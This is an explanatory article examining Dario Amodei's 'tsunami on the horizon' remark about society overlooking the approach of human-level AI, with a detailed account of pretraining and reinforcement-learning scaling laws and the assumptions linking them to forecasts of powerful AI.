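# Dario Amodei's "tsunami on the horizon" claim that society is in denial about human-level AI

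## What Amodei said and what he meant by human-level AI

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. On 24 February 2026, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath released a podcast interview in which Amodei compared advanced AI to a tsunami already visible on the horizon, which people were explaining away as a trick of the light. Newspapers and technology sites repeated the comparison, and it became shorthand for the larger claim that AI is about to match human intelligence and that society is refusing to face it. Amodei said less than some summaries suggest, and he did not define human-level intelligence in the widely quoted passage.

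### The speaker and the setting

Amodei studied physics, took a doctorate in biophysics and expected to become a professor. He told Kamath that he turned to AI because the biology he was studying had begun to look too complicated for humans to understand (The Singju Post, 2026). He worked at Baidu and Google, then joined OpenAI a few months after it started and led research there for several years. He and a few colleagues left to found Anthropic. He says they believed that bigger models trained on more data would keep getting much better, and that anyone building tools to match the human brain should do it carefully. OpenAI's leaders came to accept the first idea, he says, but never convinced him that they were serious about the second. Anthropic is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company appoints most of its board.

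The interview took place in Bangalore, where Anthropic had opened an office on 16 February. Anthropic (2026) described India as the second-largest market for Claude.ai. Amodei had also given a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which drew at least 20 heads of state and government according to *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). Kamath co-founded the stockbroker Zerodha and hosts the podcast "People by WTF", whose audience he describes as aspiring Indian entrepreneurs. The tsunami passage takes up fewer than two hundred words of a conversation that runs for a little over an hour. They also discussed career advice, consciousness and stem cells, and Amodei declined to give a stock tip. Fortune (2026) focused instead on Amodei's unease at how much power a few AI companies had gathered, partly by chance.

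### Models, training and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response, such as an answer, a translation or computer code. It consists of a huge set of numbers rather than rules that someone wrote out. The numbers start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the output.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through a very large collection of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. Engineers track progress with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. Developers started with mathematics contests and moved on to programming, as Amodei explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in another interview that February, *Dario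 Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Mathematics and code suit RL because they offer verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked easily and objectively, for example by running a program's tests. Amodei's examples of work that is hard to verify are planning a mission to Mars and writing a novel. Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model.

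An agent is a model given a goal, some tools and permission to keep acting. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, a coding agent opens the files, changes them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic sells one called Claude Code. Kamath had recently hired a developer to sit with him for a couple of hours a day while he learned to use such tools. He said he did this largely from fear of missing out.

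### The tsunami passage

Kamath had read Amodei's two long essays about the future. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what AI might do for medicine, poverty and government if everything went right, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) sets out the dangers. To Kamath this looked like a 180-degree turn from optimism to scepticism, and he asked whether a particular moment had caused it.

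Amodei said his perspective had not changed. He said he had started thinking about the second essay almost as soon as he finished the first, but it took him a year to write. When Kamath asked again, Amodei described what had gone better and worse than he expected. He was pleased with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which he compared to scanning a brain with an MRI. Researchers had found individual units that correspond to specific concepts, and circuits that keep track of rhymes in a poem. He was also encouraged by work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as their makers intend.

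The public had disappointed Amodei. He found it surprising that society shows so little recognition of what is about to happen when we are "so close to these models reaching the level of human intelligence." He compared the situation to a tsunami that is near enough to see but that people explain away by saying, "That's just a trick of the light." He added that the public was not aware of the risks, that governments had therefore not acted on them, and that some people even held an ideology of accelerating as fast as possible. Overall, he thought the technical work on controlling AI had gone maybe a little better than he expected and society's awareness maybe a little worse, which left him about where he had been a few years earlier.

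Amodei's most quoted warning of the year was one item in an evenly balanced tally. He presents the closeness of human-level AI as his own view ("in my view") and gives no reason for it in the passage. The missing reason is easy to overlook because the tsunami in his comparison is real. Doubters in the comparison have seen the water and invented an excuse, which leaves out people who have looked at the same evidence and come to a different estimate.

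### The argument behind the image

Amodei gives his argument in pieces at three points in the interview, the first and last nearly an hour apart, so listeners have to put it together.

The first is his explanation of scaling laws, about six minutes in. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's loss, or its score on some task, and the model's size, the amount of data and the compute. Kamath asked for very simple terms, and Amodei compared training to a chemical reaction whose ingredients are data, compute and model size. In his comparison, the reaction stops if one ingredient runs short, and combining them in proportion produces fire, which stands for intelligence. When Kamath asked what intelligence was, Amodei listed abilities that can be tested: translating a language, writing code and answering questions correctly about a story. He said that five years earlier no computer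 could write a one-page essay on a question or add a feature to a program on request.

The second place is the tsunami passage. The third is the end of the interview, when Kamath asked what Amodei knew that he and his audience did not. Amodei said not much, since anyone could derive most of his worldview from public information. But over ten years he had watched people dismiss conclusions because they seemed too weird or too big a change, or because nobody else appeared to believe them. Extending a simple curve had repeatedly led him to predict something that almost no one expected and that then happened. He said it was almost as if "you can predict the future for free," but added that doing so takes some empirical knowledge and intuition as well as logic.

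Put together, the three passages give five premises.

1. Capability rises predictably with scale. This is the chemical reaction: more data, more compute and a larger model yield more intelligence, with a few modifications such as RL that Amodei regards as minor.
2. The trend puts human-level AI near. Amodei asserts this in the tsunami passage, and the method behind it, extending the curve, appears only in his closing remark.
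3. Society does not recognise this. He presents it as an observation and cites no survey.
4. People explain it away. They have an account of why the wave is not a wave, and the account is wrong.
5. Governments therefore have not acted. The "therefore" is Amodei's own, and it makes this a claim about cause.

Getting from the first premise to the second takes two more assumptions. One is that the curve will continue long enough. Amodei admits this in the January essay, where he writes that the exponential has a decade-long record behind it but that its continuation "is not certain". The other is that the scores measure progress toward human intelligence. A model that scores ever higher at translation, code and questions about stories is improving at those tasks, but one still has to show that they add up to what people mean by human intelligence.

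The third premise could be true even if the first two were false, since a society can fail to believe something false. The fourth depends on the first two, because people can't explain away a tsunami that isn't coming, so the charge against the doubters is only as well supported as the forecast.

It is also unclear whom Amodei means by "society". When Patel asked what had surprised him most in three years, he gave much the same answer he would later give Kamath, the lack of public recognition, and said it applied to people both "within the bubble and outside the bubble". That would include much of the technology industry. Yet in a footnote to the January essay, Amodei had written that the public, compared with policymakers, does seem very concerned about AI risks, though he thought some of the concern misplaced (he mentions water use). A month later he told Kamath that public awareness of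 the risks was missing. The two statements may be compatible if the public worries about AI in general without believing that human-level systems are close. But he did not draw that distinction in the interview, and the meaning of the third premise depends on whether it concerns how fast AI is advancing or how dangerous it is.

The same slide occurs in the fifth premise, where Amodei starts with people who do not see how capable the models are becoming and ends with governments that do not act on risk. Someone could accept everything he says about capability and still oppose regulation, which roughly describes the accelerationists he also mentions there. They can hardly be accused of dismissing the wave as a trick of the light, because they want it to arrive sooner.

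The fourth premise uses the word "denial", which Amodei did not. Denial here means rejecting a well-supported conclusion because it is unwelcome, rather than not knowing it or disputing it for reasons. Telecomlive's *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath's podcast has Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warning* reported him as warning that too many people are "in denial", but that is the reporter's paraphrase. Frank Landymore, in *Anthropic CEO Warns of "Tsunami" on Horizon*, went further and took Amodei to be suggesting that anyone who disbelieves him is lying to themselves. Amodei's image of people inventing explanations invites that reading, but his closing remark suggests something milder. In it, doubters think an outcome would be too strange, assume somebody else is dealing with it, or notice that no one around them expects it. These common habits of mind may well lead people astray, but none of them requires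 finding the conclusion unwelcome.

### Two things the interview does not contain

Amodei gave Kamath no date for human-level AI. The nearest he came was "so close". Some summaries give one anyway. Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), an online digest of the episode, says he placed the models "weeks or months" from matching human intelligence, but nothing like that appears in the transcript. Other reports were accurate, including the news agency story that ran as Free Press Journal's *'AI Tsunami' Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026), which quoted the passage and left the timing as vague as Amodei had.

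Amodei discussed timelines elsewhere. In his New Delhi speech, he spoke of "a small number of years", according to NDTV. A January article in Fortune (2026) interpreted his new essay as predicting AI as capable as all humans within two years, although Amodei had written that it could come that soon or take considerably longer. A reader who knew those figures might easily assume that he gave them in the Kamath interview too.

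Many accounts of Amodei's views also mistakenly treat the "country of geniuses in a data center", his nickname for the kind of AI he expects, as what the tsunami stands for. The phrase comes up once in the interview, much later than the tsunami remark, after Kamath asks what will become of India's IT services companies when their customers can run the tools themselves. Amodei replied that relationships and work in the physical world would protect some firms for a while, but that in the long run AI might be better than most humans at basically everything, including robotics and the human touch. He said that prospect goes beyond the country of geniuses "because that's purely virtual."

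It is still reasonable to connect the phrase with the tsunami, because Amodei often uses the phrase elsewhere for the level of AI he thinks is near. But both the connection and the definition have to come from those other statements.

### The six-part definition of powerful AI

Amodei gave the definition in the 2024 essay, where he used the term "powerful AI", and repeated it almost word for word in January 2026. The model he describes would probably be similar in form to today's language models, though it might combine several models or be trained differently. He lists six properties it would have.

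1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has proved, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
2. It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, from video and sound to a keyboard and the internet. With these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does all of this more skilfully than the most capable humans.
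3. Someone can give it a job that takes hours, days or weeks, and it will go away and do the job as a smart employee would, coming back with questions where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software slows it down.
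6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, with some of them specially trained for particular work.

The speed range is based on 2024 models, which according to a footnote could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. In the January essay, Amodei illustrates the scale by asking the reader to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and then to think like the national security adviser who has to write a report on the situation.

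This standard is demanding because a system has to meet all six conditions at once. A model that proved great theorems but needed a person to steer it every hour would fail the third condition. The definition is loose in other respects. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, engineering or programming, so the comparison is a figure of speech for "the very best people", and "most relevant fields" doesn't specify which fields count or how many a system may miss. Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems across different domains, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether such a single ability exists.

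Powerful AI is close to what many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Amodei dislikes the term AGI because he considers it imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype, and he offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another name for what he means. He is less strict about the terms in conversation. He told Patel that even "AGI or powerful AI" would not spread through the economy infinitely fast, as though the two were much the same. His written definition of powerful AI is more specific than most uses of AGI, since it covers the number of copies and their speed as well as what one copy can do.

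The definition also describes something far more capable than an average person. "Human-level AI" could naturally describe a system that does office work as well as a typical office worker, which would have enormous economic effects without coming near the first condition. Amodei's own wording varies. *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026), a transcript of the New Delhi speech, quotes him describing the country of geniuses as AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things". That is a much lower bar than beating Nobel laureates in their own fields. In the January essay he wrote of AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything". When he told Kamath that the models were close to "the level of human intelligence", he could have meant any of these, and people will judge the tsunami claim very differently depending on which they assume.

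Beating experts at a single task does not make a system powerful AI either. Amodei notes that computers have long been better than people at arithmetic while being unable, on their own, to do most of what people do. In a more recent example from the same essay, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, scored higher than any job applicant ever had on an engineering test the company often gives them. He does not conclude that the model could replace engineers. He points out that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, installing, managing machines and deciding what to change next. He made a similar point to Kamath about radiologists, saying that AI now reads scans better than they do, but that there are no fewer radiologists because they spend their time talking patients through the results.

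Amodei gave his view of where AI stood in February 2026 most clearly in the other interview. Patel complained that people sometimes talk as if AGI had basically arrived and only slow adoption were hiding it. Amodei said he did not believe that we were basically at AGI. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, "we would know it," as would everyone in the room and everyone in Washington. "We don't have that now," he said, and he called this very clear.

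That remark narrows his accusation. In his view, people had failed to extend a curve and believe the result before it arrived. They had not overlooked an existing human-level AI, because by his own account there wasn't one, and nobody in Washington would have missed it if there had been. Trusting a forecast is harder than looking at the horizon, and how much people can be blamed for not doing so depends on how well the curve supports the forecast.

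## What scaling laws predict

Amodei told Kamath that training an AI model is like a chemical reaction, which stops if one ingredient runs short. He was simplifying mathematics from the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, on which he is the last-named author. The comparison is fairly faithful to the paper, except that Amodei described the ingredients as producing intelligence, whereas in the paper they produce lower loss.

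### The power law

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The loss, which some researchers call log-perplexity, is the average of these scores over a large body of text. It can't reach zero on ordinary text, because nobody could be sure from "I really like" whether the next word was "chocolate" or "cheese".

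Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models at OpenAI and measured how the loss changed. When they spent compute efficiently and no other ingredient was short, the results fitted a power law:

L = (k/C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

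The improvements are very small relative to the increase in scale, but they are dependable. Some of the trends in the paper held as scale grew by a factor of more than ten million. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points fall on a straight line, which is the closest match in the literature to the simple curve that Amodei says he has been extending for ten years.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for model size and for the amount of data, but each held only while the other was large enough not to limit performance. When they enlarged the model and kept the data fixed, the gains shrank.

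### The limiting ingredient

Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put both ingredients into one formula. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

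A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text has a size penalty of 0.16 and a data penalty of 0.25, which gives a loss of about 2.10. Making the model ten times larger cuts the size penalty to 0.07 and the loss to about 2.02, but leaves the data penalty unchanged. Each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less, so improvement slows gradually rather than stopping abruptly. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have a loss of about 1.94. Getting below that would take more text or better text, though the formula doesn't cover text quality.

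DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Using about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla (lower is better), and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues fitted its own experiments very well, but its advice to put most of any extra compute into model size was poor.

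The 2022 constants have problems too. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data points from one of the 2022 paper's graphs and refitted the formula. The published constants fit the recovered points poorly. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The new estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

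| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 300 billion | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| 100 billion | 300 billion | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Unlimited | 300 billion | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| 10 billion | 3 trillion | 1.98 | 2.03 |
| 100 billion | 3 trillion | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At 300 billion tokens, the two fits predict nearly the same loss. The difference grows with the amount of data and reaches 0.13 at the floor, the lowest loss that scaling can reach. Two reasonable readings of the same experiments therefore give similar predictions for the next model but different estimates of how much improvement is left in total. Amodei's forecast needs the curve to hold for only a few more years, so this uncertainty weakens it less than it would weaken a forecast about the distant future.

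### The Big Blob of Compute

These laws cover pretraining. Amodei's own belief is broader, and older than either paper. He told Patel that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", at a time when language models were one line of research among many and other teams were training systems to play Go and video games. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little and a few basic things matter a great deal. He recalled seven of them:

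1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data and how broad a range it covers.
4. How long training lasts.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal through RL.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which serves the same purpose of keeping training numerically stable.

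Amodei was vague about the boundary between the last two. His best example illustrates the third. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other kinds of text. Its successor, GPT-2, was trained on a wide range of web text, and its improvements began to generalize. Amodei expects the same to happen with RL as developers widen the range of tasks.

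The hypothesis has no exponents, so it can't be used to predict how much a given amount of compute will improve a model. It is also hard to refute, because many clever techniques can be counted as "quality of the data" or "an objective that can keep scaling". Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much better data and better model recipes each contributed. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Amodei can cite the second number, since six years of improvements in model design helped fairly little. But the first number depended on filtering and selection methods that people had to invent, and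 it seems odd not to call those technique. The experiment also used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and the balance could differ in large models.

### Whether reinforcement learning follows a law

Late in the Kamath interview, Amodei revised his list of ingredients. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said static data was becoming less important and "dynamic data", meaning the model's own attempts at problems during RL, more important.

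Reinforcement learning (RL) offers a way around a shortage of text, but Hoffmann's formula doesn't cover it. D in that formula counts the tokens that the model learns to predict, and no term counts a thousand attempts at the same algebra problem. Predicting gains from RL, if it is possible, requires a separate scaling law.

Patel raised this objection, telling Amodei that no scaling law for RL was publicly known. Amodei replied that RL was behaving as pretraining had. He said other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests were "log-linear" in the length of training, and Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. If one tenfold increase takes a model from 40% to 55%, the next takes it to 70%. The pattern can't continue past 100%, so at best it describes the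 middle of a curve.

Some public work on the whole curve already existed. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time comparing ways of doing RL on language models. They found that the success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1/(1 + (M/C)^s)

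C is the RL compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s equal to 1, a model achieves 9% of that gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M. The middle of the curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as Amodei described, but the curve then flattens.

Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a run of 100,000 processor-hours from its earlier stages, which supports the claim that RL is predictable. They also found that performance levels off at different ceilings under different training methods, and that many popular refinements affect how quickly a model approaches its ceiling more than how high the ceiling is. However, their curves describe success on problems resembling the training problems, so neither a ceiling nor steady improvement on one set of mathematics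 questions implies the same for ability in general.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that the gains exist but argues that they take too much compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two graphs that OpenAI had published for o1, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of working before it answers. One plotted contest scores against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute the finished model used per answer. By Ord's reading, raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute per answer, or about 10,000 times as much compute for RL. Part of the reason is that a model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

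Ord thinks the early gains looked cheap because companies started with so little RL that they could multiply it many times without adding much to the total cost of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the cost of the whole training run. He also thinks much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning, which add to the cost of every answer.

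Evidence published since Ord's essay is more favorable to RL than the essay might suggest, though it doesn't settle the argument. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He credits much of the difference to RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast the capability of open-weight models rises when pretraining loss stays the same. Using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he calculated a rate about half that of the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. So roughly half the progress in that group came from something other than better text prediction. But neither comparison separates the effect of RL from that of the longer reasoning it makes useful,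 which is the distinction Ord cares about.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the research group's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup came at about the time companies turned to RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025, and that each then held a steady pace. He suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale RL at different times. If he is right, RL produced one lasting speedup at each company, which fits Amodei's account but gives no reason to expect another doubling of the pace.

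### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outsiders had to take the companies' word for how pretraining was going. Amodei told Patel in February that the pretraining laws "have continued going" and were still giving gains. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted AI developers to use loss as a shared measure when setting safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values aren't comparable with the losses near 2 in the table above,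 which were measured on a different kind of text.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that two straight lines fitted it, with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, a fall from 0.9 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years.

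The standard laws predict the opposite shape. If a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, its loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each drop is smaller than the last. A floor such as Hoffmann's E makes the slowdown worse. For the line to bend downwards, either compute has to grow much faster than before or something besides compute has to improve. With the 2020 exponent, lowering the loss from 0.9 by 0.022 takes roughly 1.6 times the compute, and lowering it by 0.156 takes roughly 45 times. The exact figures are unreliable because the exponent comes from older models and different text, but such a large difference is hard to explain if the company simply carried on as before.

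One possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that this matches what was already known: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the loss should soon return to a gentler slope. If AI systems have instead started to speed up the research itself, the steep slope would continue. There is less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to tell which explanation is right, though the catch-up explanation needs fewer new assumptions.

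Part of the bend may also come from how it was measured. OpenAI tested its models on code, and newer models train on more code, so Ord is concerned that they could improve on this test without getting better at predicting text in general. Ivanov's results changed little whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture, but he studied open models, so this is only indirect reassurance about OpenAI's. Mowshowitz also mentions a small test sample and a possible failure to correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, but he doubts that the bend is an artefact.

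None of this refutes the scaling laws, because a scaling law applies to one combination of training method and data. If a developer improves either, the whole curve shifts. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University, estimates that such improvements halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it mixes gains from scale with gains from better methods or data. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the models' losses match what a scaling law would have predicted.

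So Amodei was right that pretraining could still produce gains, and people who thought it had hit a wall by 2025 were wrong. But the public record is not enough to confirm that the laws themselves "have continued going", in the sense of predicting the results in advance. Someone who extended OpenAI's line in January 2026, as Amodei recommends doing with simple curves, would have underestimated the coming year's rate of progress by a factor of seven. Progress faster than the line predicted supports his conclusion, but not his method of extending curves.

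Anthropic has since published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and it also shows loss falling over time. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because each company uses its own data and units.

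### From loss to "general cognitive capabilities"

Amodei attributes much more to AI's scaling laws than they contain. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows, and that powerful AI is likely if they hold for another year or two.

The laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann predict loss, and Khatri's curve for RL predicts success only on a particular kind of problem. None has a term for general ability. Loss falls with compute as a power law with a very small exponent, so a million times the compute halves the loss, which is not what most readers would understand by "exponential". Ability could still grow exponentially if small reductions in loss bring large gains in ability, or if compute and methods improve fast enough. But the exponential growth would then come from those additional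 relationships, each of which needs its own evidence.

Some evidence links a model's loss to its capability. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka is struck by how well it still tracks the performance people see in practice. Pachocki goes further and argues that most other AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

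Pretraining loss is only loosely linked to capability, though. OpenAI's models became far more capable between 2023 and late 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss dropped steeply, but two broad capability indexes stayed on trend. METR researchers tentatively suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss doesn't measure (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

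Even where loss and ability move together, a forecast of the next model's loss isn't enough to predict what that model will be able to do. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. That may well be right, but no scaling law specifies which abilities would appear at that loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

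## From scaling laws to a date for human-level AI

A scaling law predicts the loss of a model that nobody has built yet. Amodei's claim that AI models are close to human intelligence requires four more steps of reasoning.

1. Lower loss brings broader ability.
2. Compute and data keep growing for long enough.
3. Skill on verifiable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check.
4. No missing ability blocks the last stretch.

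The forecast fails if any one of these steps fails. If the steps were independent, each would need an average probability of about 84% for the forecast to have a 50% chance of being right, and more than 97% for a 90% chance. They aren't fully independent, since a company with more compute can run more experiments in search of a missing ability. But the arithmetic helps explain how people can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

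### Lower loss and broader ability

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that adding compute and training tasks reliably improves AI at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Citing GPT-2 as an early example, he told Patel that the model continued the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

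He was more careful about this step in an August 2023 interview with Patel. He said that anyone could more or less predict the basic scaling laws, but that the detailed abilities people want to know about were much harder to predict. He thought published results already showed the loss curves starting to bend. He suggested that the last small reductions in loss might matter most, and might make the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by another physicist. If so, abilities could keep growing even as the reductions in loss shrank, but he admitted this was hard to assess. He also said he was sceptical of any precise mathematical prediction and that AI was on "a metaphorical exponential". By June 2026 he was claiming an actual exponential, although the formulas hadn't changed.

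Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, objects that Amodei has reinterpreted the scaling laws to mean progress that is jagged in detail but smooth overall. He compares this to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip and which people later reinterpreted so that it would still hold. A reinterpreted law can still describe something real, and computers did keep getting faster. But it becomes harder to say what would count as the law failing, and so harder to use it to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

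Predicting a date for human-level AI also requires a definition of human level. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had once expected the range of human intelligence to be narrow, with the village idiot and Einstein close together on the scale. Instead, models entered the human range at different times for different tasks. They could write a page without using the letter E while still making silly mistakes in simple proofs. "Intelligence isn't a spectrum," he concluded. If so, there is no single point at which AI reaches human level.

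### Whether compute and data will last

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Cam Kerry of the Brookings Institution asked Amodei what would happen if developers ran out of data around 2030. Amodei said that a year or two earlier he would have listed a lack of data as one of the three things most likely to stop progress. He had become less worried because reasoning models can learn from the reasoning they generate. He also thought models might reach genius level after two or three more years of growth, before the data ran out.

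His new top three were a military conflict that cut off the supply of chips, a stock market fall that left AI companies short of capital, and the discovery that learning from a model's own working was less broadly useful than it seemed. Better AI research would do little to prevent the conflict or the market fall.

Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than Amodei expected. He told Patel in February 2026 that it had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. By June the rate had passed $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. That is fivefold growth in about five months, which is much faster than tenfold in a year.

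Patel asked why, if a country of geniuses was so close, Anthropic wasn't buying all the compute it could. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to guess its revenue well in advance. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He was fairly confident about the technology, but less sure how soon customers would pay for it. His reply is sensible, but it makes the growth of compute depend partly on diffusion, the spread of AI into actual use.

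### Tasks that are hard to check

Amodei is least certain about tasks whose results are hard to verify. He told Patel there was a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years. He assigned 5% to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the remaining 5% to the possibility that models never fully master work such as writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. He had no such reservation about programming, where he expected AI to handle the whole process within one or two years.

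Patel thought Amodei's distinction between verifiable and unverifiable work suggested that the models did not truly generalise, since people learn to do both. Amodei replied that skills were already carrying over from one to the other, which was why he was almost sure. The failure he could imagine was partial, with models doing all the verifiable work and much of the rest, but never all of it.

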